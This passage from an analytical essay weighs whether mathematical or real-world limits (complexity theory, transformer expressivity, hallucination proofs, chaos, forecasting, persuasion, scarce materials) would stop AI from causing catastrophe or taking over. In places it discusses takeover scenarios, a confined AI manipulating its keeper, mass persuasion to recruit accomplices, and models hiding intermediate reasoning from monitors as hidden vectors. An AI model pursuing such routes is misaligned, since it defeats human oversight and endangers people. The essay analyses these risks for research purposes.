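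The weak point in Lucas's argument is the condition that the system is consistent. The human can see that G is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too. To be sure of G itself, the human would have to know that the system was consistent, and nobody could check this for a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician believes. Mathematicians themselves sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs. Even if Lucas were right, machines would be unable to establish certain statements of arithmetic, and they wouldn't need to establish those statements to attack a power grid.

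### Hard problems and free lunches

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, though nobody has proved it.

The travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest round trip through n cities, is a standard example. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. A method from 1962 avoids comparing them all by storing the shortest path through each subset of cities. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. The number of steps still more than doubles with each extra city, so this method is impractical for hundreds of cities. But in 2006 researchers using better methods found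 a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

NP-hardness doesn't rule this out because it concerns the worst case. If the experts are right, every fast method fails on some instances, but those instances may be rare or unimportant. The same limit applies to people. Someone planning deliveries or an attack rarely needs the best possible plan.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when we average over all possible problems. Suppose each of ten objects is red or blue and a learner has seen the colours of six. The other four can be coloured in 16 ways. If all 16 are equally likely, every rule for guessing the remaining colours is right half the time on average.

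The assumption that every pattern is equally likely is false in the real world, and humans could not learn anything if it were true. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a good model exists for any particular computable function. Success depends on whether the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the problem. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs well. The theorems don't identify any task at which AI will fail.

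### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other theorems apply specifically to transformers, the networks behind current language models. In each pass, a transformer sends text through a fixed number of layers and produces one token, a word or part of a word. The number of successive processing steps in a pass therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text.

A single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with gates that include majority votes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a model can solve when it may write intermediate tokens before it answers.

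| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | Among other things, anything a finite-state machine can compute |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

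A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The last row covers most of what people usually mean by feasible computation. It relies on the result that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing roughly t tokens.

The claim that a single pass can't imitate every finite-state machine depends on the unproven but widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. The positive results assume small changes to the usual design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. They show that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. *Encoder-Decoder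 Transformers* (2026) summarises a similar result by Li and colleagues for transformers with finite precision, in which intermediate steps let a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need many more.

### A task that needs intermediate steps

Put five letters in a row, ABCDE, and rearrange them by following a list of instructions. Three possible instructions are:

- P: move the first letter to third place.
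- Q: move the third letter to the end.
- R: swap the first two letters, and swap the last two.

The list P, Q, R turns ABCDE into BCADE, then BCDEA, then CBDAE. The order matters, because Q, P, R gives DBACE. Instructions of this kind can put the letters in 60 different arrangements, so a guess is right one time in 60. A finite-state machine with 60 states can keep track of them. Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements A₅, and He, Fan and colleagues (2026) used it to test the theory in *Ceiling of a Task*.

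A transformer that has to answer in one pass has a fixed number of layers in which to combine the instructions, and it must combine them in sequence, unlike turns of a clock hand, which can be added in any order. In one study, He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and even gave them the correct running result at every position during training. Models with two layers could follow about the first 8 instructions, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight layers about 110. More layers raise the limit, but for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long to follow.

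If the model writes out BCADE, BCDEA, CBDAE and so on before it answers, it can produce each arrangement in one pass, because each depends only on the previous one and the next instruction. Small models trained to do this got every list right at all lengths up to 128, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

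Large general-purpose models did much worse, even with written steps. He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. It answered correctly 62 per cent of the time on lists of four instructions and 29 per cent on lists of eight. On longer lists, no Qwen3 model they tried was right more than 7.5 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because writing out the steps makes the task possible for a transformer. A different model might do it reliably.

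The model could also write a short program that stores the five letters, reads the instructions one at a time and rearranges the letters accordingly. An ordinary computer would process a million instructions in about a second. He and colleagues didn't test this, but their theorem doesn't rule it out, because the program's loop runs outside the transformer. If the instructions are in a file, the model has to write only a few lines of code, however long the list is.

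He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed number of passes can reach. This ceiling is method-bound, and current reasoning models already use a method that can exceed it. The theorem may be more useful for monitoring AI. On tasks like this one, a model has to record its intermediate results somewhere between passes, where an overseer might be able to read them. But the record need not be in a form that people understand. A model could do the same work by passing itself long sequences of hidden vectors instead of words.

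### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a far broader conclusion from the amount of computation a model does in a single pass. Their theorem concerns a prompt of N tokens containing a task of size n, where n is smaller than N. They claim that if the task's computational complexity is n³ or higher, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

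The proof assumes that the model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, whatever the prompt asks, where d is the length of the vectors that represent tokens. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. The proof then uses the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which implies that computers can solve some problems in n³ steps but not in n².

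But N² × d covers only the computation in one pass. The Llama figure comes to about 6.4 billion operations per token, so if the model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it would do roughly 600 times as much work as it did to read the prompt. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each step still has the same complexity and the models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem answers the first objection, since a long enough series of limited steps can carry out any feasible computation. The second is fair, since a language model couldn't practically write out 420 million steps to plan a route through 20 cities, but it could write a program that carries them out.

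One of the paper's own examples shows that the proof fails even for a single pass. The proof assumes that a task of complexity n³ needs more operations than the model performs, but the model's work grows with N, which can be far larger than n. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain the matrices' 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, the task needs a million multiplications, while a single pass performs at least 400 million operations, even before multiplying by d. The model may well get the answer wrong, but a shortage of operations would not be the reason.

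Another example, listing every string of k tokens, is also impossible for people and ordinary computers once k is large. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" and that researchers are combining models with more rigorous software.

They also conclude that agents can't reliably check one another's work on complex tasks. If that were generally true, people could not rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems. Their example is a claim that a route is the shortest, which is hard to check. But many other answers are much easier to check than to find, such as the prime factors of a large number.

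### Proofs that language models must make mistakes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the idea that a model can't produce only true statements unless it can, in effect, tell true statements from false ones. They prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_iiv is the rate at which it misclassifies statements when used to judge whether they are valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often such statements occur in the training data.

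The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. For these, the error rate is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training data, and the errors in real data would raise the rate further.

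However, the theorem applies to base models, which have learned only to imitate the distribution of their training text. A system could avoid errors by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, using a calculator for sums and saying "I don't know" to everything else. In the formula, such a system has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues think errors persist after further training partly because most tests reward guessing. They suggest telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90 per cent confident and taking off nine points for a wrong answer, so that guessing with less confidence lowers the expected score.

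The theorem is about average error rates, so the errors aren't confined to rare cases, but people can't guess facts such as a stranger's birthday either. Whether errors protect against catastrophe depends on how much they hinder the attacker. Someone who can test an exploit in seconds can fail hundreds of times and keep trying, whereas a failed laboratory experiment may waste weeks. Mistakes are therefore a bigger obstacle to biological weapons than to cyberattacks, but no theorem establishes how often a model must make them once it can look facts up and check its work.

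Related proofs have similar gaps. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that their result doesn't cover mistakes on problems within a model's computational abilities. Inevitable hallucinations can also be rare, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala contains no notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct new scientific discovery.

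### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim a much stronger result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any such systems built soon will be "at best decoys".

In an idealised problem called AI-by-Learning, an engineer can collect as many examples as needed of how people behave in various situations. The task is to find a program of limited length that, in new situations, behaves as a person might noticeably more often than chance would. The theorem is that no feasible method can do this.

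The proof uses a problem that mathematicians know to be intractable. Given sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, the problem is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A general method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem. If the method found a program that beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if it failed, they would not. No feasible method can solve the problem, so, according to the argument, no feasible method for AI-by-Learning exists.

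Guerzhoy found the flaw in the step between the two problems. The labelled samples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about human behaviour, which is highly structured. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on arbitrary labels, and so might not solve the intractable problem. The proof does establish that no feasible method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, but computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

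He illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet labels, the same proof would show that learning to recognise these images is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. A similar substitution would even show that the trivial task of learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

Success in AI-by-Learning also requires only a noticeable advantage over chance. If the theorem held for actual human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how language models predict the words people write so much better than chance. Children also learn a great deal from examples, helped by brains that evolution has prepared for it. According to a Neerlandistiek (2024) report of a talk by van Rooij, the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions make learning possible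 for both children and neural networks.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, allow for learners with helpful biases, and show that the unlearnable parts of human behaviour are interesting. For example, nobody can predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key, but that is no sign of limited intelligence. Even a correct proof would cover only learning from examples of human behaviour, and AI can also learn by trial and error, as chess programs do.

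### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The longest argument of this kind is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), a book by Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form a computer could run. Complex systems exchange energy with their surroundings, change their own parts over time and react differently in different contexts. Since computers can run only mathematical models, they conclude that AI that matches human intelligence is impossible.

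In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the long-run average along one path equals the average over all possible paths. Their example of a non-ergodic process, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth over all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins as often as they lose shrinks by an average of about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while this player has about half a per cent of their stake left.

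A learning algorithm minimises its average error on past examples. That average reliably predicts future errors only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human life they never do, so a low error in training does not guarantee a low error in new situations.

The premise is reasonable, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove failure. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. Yet they are strict materialists and accept that a complex system's behaviour might be computable if anyone knew its equations and starting state. They claim that nobody can obtain these. This claim about what scientists and training algorithms will be able to find is much harder to prove than a theorem about what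 computers can compute.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes two objections to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They discuss only the kinds of mathematical model that we know, so at most they show that the task is impossible in practice with current techniques. An AI also may not need a perfect model, since people drive cars and hold conversations without one.

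Simon (2023), in a review for the journal *Dialectica*, develops the second objection into a dilemma. If people cope with complex systems such as hurricanes, they do so with rough models, the best of which often already run on computers. If rough models aren't good enough, people don't cope either. He also distinguishes copying a particular system from building another of the same type. We can't predict exactly where a given hurricane will come ashore, but we can simulate realistic hurricanes. Similarly, it may be possible to build a different system with human-level intelligence even if it is impossible to copy a particular person's brain.

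Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that AI can't cope with sequences absent from its training data. The evidence so far is against them, at least in cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra exploited flaws that became public only after its training data ended. They could reply that new software flaws resemble old ones, but that resemblance also helps attackers, and an AI that could only adapt old methods to new targets could still do enormous damage. Even if machines could never reach full human intelligence, that would not establish the claim in the title of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

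### What a protective theorem would have to prove

To support the hope for a ceiling, a theorem would need to show roughly that no system anyone could build, with any tools and any realistic amount of time and memory, has more than a tiny chance of performing some task X in real-world conditions. Every route to the catastrophe would also have to require X.

Nobody has a mathematical definition of a task like "overpower humanity", and whether an AI could do it depends partly on how people defend themselves. People have already done many of the smaller steps, such as breaking into power grids, making biological weapons and talking whole nations into war. A theorem showing that no computer could do such tasks would therefore have to identify something brains can do that computers can't. Penrose looked for it in quantum physics, but convinced few neuroscientists or physicists. Without such a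 difference, a theorem could rule out only tasks beyond human ability, and large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous even if they couldn't do those tasks.

Mathematics can, however, protect particular secrets. In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that a message encrypted with a one-time pad reveals nothing but its length to anyone without the key. This cipher combines the message with a random key of the same length, which the sender and receiver use only once. The proof covers every message and every method of attack, so even a superintelligent AI with unlimited compute could not break the cipher without the key. Most everyday encryption relies instead on problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be hard. With either kind of encryption, an attacker can still try to steal the key or trick someone into revealing the message.

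## Whether more intelligence keeps producing more power

If most problems were like breaking a one-time pad, which no amount of intelligence makes possible, AI could become far more intelligent than people without becoming much more powerful. Its intelligence might have no ceiling, but beyond some point further gains would stop changing outcomes.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use "headroom" to mean how far a superintelligence could outperform people. A task can have little headroom because people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that not even a superintelligence could do it well.

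### Games

Games are the easiest place to measure how far machines could surpass the best humans. Marion Tinsley, a draughts world champion, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so even a perfect program would have gained little against Tinsley.

Chess has much more headroom. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

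1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The best programs are rated around 3,650 on lists that compare programs with each other. The two scales match only roughly, but a gap of 750 points would give Carlsen an expected score of 1.3 per cent, or about one draw in 38 games and no wins.

Draws limit how often chess programs can beat each other. When AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, another leading program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Most experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, even a perfect program could only draw against an opponent that never makes a losing mistake. But perfect play is so far above human level that this limit doesn't help a human opponent.

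The gap may be even wider in Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100–0 after three days of training. Nobody knows how far today's programs are from perfect play.

A superhuman player can lose. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional, by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found using another program. Skill also can't make up for every disadvantage. A perfect chess player who started without a queen would almost certainly lose to a careful grandmaster, and an AI that tried to take over the world might start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

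In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games are a misleading guide to how AI will perform at other tasks. Machines win at chess because people calculate slowly, but few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. Many real-world tasks have partly random outcomes, so some error is unavoidable, and people are already close to the minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than trained humans, especially humans working in teams with simple tools.

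### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Chaos is one source of unavoidable error. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially, so that predictions soon become useless even when the rules are known. Heninger's worked example, in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, is a ball that bounces without friction between three round discs of radius R, which are at least a distance L apart.

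Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance db apart. Because the disc is curved, the paths meet its surface at angles that differ by dθ, which is at least db/R. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the paths then separate at an angle of 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disc, the distance between them is at least

(2L/R) × db

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows fivefold with every bounce. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc.

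Better measurement helps little, because each extra bounce needs five times the precision. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and someone with a million times that precision can predict about 12. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely the ball can be located. For an 80-gram ball, a rough calculation puts that limit near 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces, although the uneven, vibrating surfaces of real balls and discs would probably spoil the prediction sooner. Heninger puts the limit at the width of an atom and says that no intelligence could predict more than about 12 bounces. That is too strict, but correcting it adds only about ten bounces, which makes little difference to the argument.

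Weather is the best-known practical case of chaos limiting prediction. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed forecasts become worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Chaos may also limit predictions about people. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects the behaviour of a whole brain. If the effect is large, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone would respond to a remark, and it would struggle to control that person precisely over the long term.

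Limits on prediction count against stories in which an AI's plan needs exact predictions at every step. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one such story, in which a confined AI says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, setting off a chain of events that no human could understand.

Most dangerous plans don't require predicting chaotic systems. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that an AI that plans well would likewise choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also concludes that the limits chaos sets would not stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. Someone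 who releases a contagious virus can't predict who will infect whom, but if each patient infects three others on average, the epidemic will grow anyway.

### Forecasting human events

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting can now be tested. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which ten professional forecasters and the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. It compared the two groups as teams, and a score of zero meant they were equally accurate. The AI team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the new score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was better. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

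In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

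In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, disputes the July claim. The human forecasts in the benchmark date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their predictions. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair objections. An independent analysis, Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026), found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices.

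If nobody can beat the market, the market may be close to the limit of what anyone can know. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses a study in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sport and 6 per cent for films. He still gives only about a 30 per cent chance to the view that little room is left, and notes that the percentages refer to root mean squared error, a measure that makes large advantages look small. For example, a forecaster who says 50 per cent for every coin-toss event has an error of 0.5. One who picks the right side 62 per cent of the time, and states that probability, cuts the error by only 3 per cent, to 0.485, but could soon get rich by betting at even odds.

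So far the results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI has caught up with the best humans without clearly passing them. But the results would also fit if AI were improving steadily and happened to be crossing the human level now. If scores stayed level with the professionals for several more tournaments while the underlying models improved, that would be good evidence of a ceiling set by the world rather than by the models.

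Tournaments may also fail to measure the kind of forecasting that gives people power. Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions, and that experts still think it is behind top superforecasters. How well AI predicts events decades away is also unknown.

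An AI that is only as accurate as the best humans could still be much more useful than they are. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one forecasting question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board.

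### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

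The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. Of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments, none was reliably better than the AI. Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap only to 4.1 points.

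The researchers also made the AI write at human speed and length, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its usual advantage seems to come from how much information it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation normally and 12 when restricted. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

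In the last experiment, the AI competed with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. Each volunteer had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the fundraisers' 6.6 pence.

But when the researchers contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

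*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. That judgment is premature for persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about getting people to act against their own interests, and they had already dismissed tests with small charitable gifts because people often give to charity voluntarily. Nobody has shown that AI can persuade people to hand over their savings, or a guard to open a laboratory, more often than a skilled fraudster can.

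However, the experiments undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, which is that human slowness doesn't matter in most tasks. Slowness accounted for the whole gap in these conversations, and AI's main advantage in forecasting is also the amount of research it can do in a short time. An AI that argues no better than a champion debater but can hold a million conversations at once has a power that no debater has. Someone looking for accomplices could contact ten million people and find 100, even if only one in 100,000 agreed.

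### Experiments, materials and time

Progress in science and industry may be limited more by the time it takes to test ideas in the real world than by a shortage of ideas. Testing a drug, for example, means waiting to see what happens to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The cars also improved by collecting data as they drove, but for safety, developers could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last.

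Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, because societies won't allow such experiments to expand rapidly. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test, an AI that did the design instantly would shorten the process from ten years to seven.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats the strength of this limit as an open question. It quotes a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a year or two after superhuman AI agents begin inventing technology, they will probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. The prediction assumes that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds plausible. It also assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding such technologies back,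 which few people have checked. Epoch AI wants researchers to choose a specific technology, state what AI could do and how many copies would be running, and estimate how long development would take.

One objection is that the future is too uncertain to predict which technologies AI could build. Epoch AI replies with the case of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. It admits that it chose its examples because they succeeded. Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI proposes modeling a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts, since if they could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. But if the billion experts failed, a smarter AI might still succeed, so this method could show that a technology is within reach but couldn't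 establish a ceiling.

Better thinking can also reduce the need for experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so an AI that was much better at choosing candidates could make most of those trials unnecessary, even if each trial took just as long.

Materials can be a harder limit. The United States spent about $2 billion on the first atomic bombs, roughly nine-tenths of it on producing enriched uranium and plutonium. A superintelligence advising the project would have saved time, but the country would still have needed huge factories. But a virus copies itself, so a shortage of material would do little to stop an attacker who already had a sample.

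### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. A clever child raised in the jungle does not learn to read or do science. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and he thought a superhuman AI in a human body would probably achieve no more than clever humans do today. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving abilities for thousands of years, yet in his view progress has been roughly linear, because bottlenecks appear whenever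 one part of a system improves.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that these arguments would also have ruled out what humans have achieved. Chimpanzees are also limited by their bodies and surroundings, but humans, with somewhat larger brains, have walked on the Moon. He adds that the differences between people are little guide to what is possible, because all human brains are nearly the same size and design. He also points out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days, and that Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people working together online.

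The comparison with chimpanzees is a good answer to the claim that large gains are impossible, but it doesn't refute all of Chollet's argument. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they built rockets, and in that time they accumulated tools and knowledge. An AI could learn from the written record instead of repeating that history, but it would still have to discover whatever nobody has written down. AlphaGo Zero is also weak evidence about fields where every answer requires an experiment.

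Yudkowsky accepts that some limits exist. He guesses that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up their field only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for their computers. But he objects to the inference he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". Something with limits can still be too powerful to defend against, just as a supernova's heat is finite but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

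### Limits that would block a catastrophe

Whether a limit in the world protects people depends on what the attacker needs.

| Limit | What it could block | What it would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Plans that need a long series of exact predictions | Epidemics, cyberattacks and other plans that work on average |
| Unavoidable error in forecasting | Reliably guessing right in a single political gamble | Plans with fallbacks, or many attempts |
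| Resistance to persuasion | Talking one well-guarded person into a disastrous act | Fraud, propaganda and finding willing accomplices |
| Slow experiments | Nothing for good, though they delay catastrophes that need new technology | Attacks with existing technology |
| Scarce materials | Nuclear weapons made by small groups | Biological weapons and cyberattacks |

Of the limits in the table, scarce materials offer the firmest protection, but only against some catastrophes. Slow experiments could delay a new kind of biological weapon by years, but the skills that worry cybersecurity agencies already exist. The limits on forecasting and persuasion matter most for takeover, where an AI would have to outwit opponents trying to stop it, though human-level judgement at great speed might be enough to do that.

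The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that once AI begins improving itself, it will become capable enough to make all claims about what it can't do irrelevant. More intelligence may overcome the limits of today's models, such as poor conditional forecasting, but it can't let an AI predict a pinball's thirtieth bounce or turn ordinary rock into enriched uranium without an industrial plant. An AI could steal uranium that someone else had enriched, though, so the uranium limit depends on how well people guard their stocks.

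## Experiments that reported a limit, and what happened next

Since 2022 several research teams have looked for limits by experiment. They took a task with simple rules, such as multiplication or a stacking puzzle, made it progressively longer, and recorded where language models began to fail. Newer models have since attempted most of the same tasks, so we can check how well the limits have held. Some researchers said only that the models of the day couldn't do a task, while others suggested that models of this kind never would.

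### Multiplying large numbers

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems that need many small steps, including multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step led to the same result. The researchers also spent $50,000 continuing the training long after scores had levelled off, in case the model eventually learned the general rule, but it didn't.

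Their explanation was that models match parts of a problem to similar parts they saw in training. On one set of problems, 82 per cent of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. They also proved that if each step has a fixed chance of going wrong and the model rarely recovers from a mistake, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as the number of steps grows.

This was a cautious claim about a limit in principle. Dziri and colleagues wrote that transformers "could be inherently limited" on such problems when used on their own, and that asking for step-by-step working would not solve this. They admitted that they lacked the budget and access to push the largest models further. They also suggested adding planning modules or ways of refining answers, so they had in mind a method-bound ceiling.

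Three years later, the limit is higher but still exists. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now get more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right without writing any working, but even the best models can't do five-digit ones this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stay above 50 per cent accuracy up to eight digits and that every model fails at 15. Multiplying 15-digit numbers would also be hard for a person with pen and paper, since the usual method takes 225 small multiplications before the adding starts, but it isn't hard for a model with a calculator.

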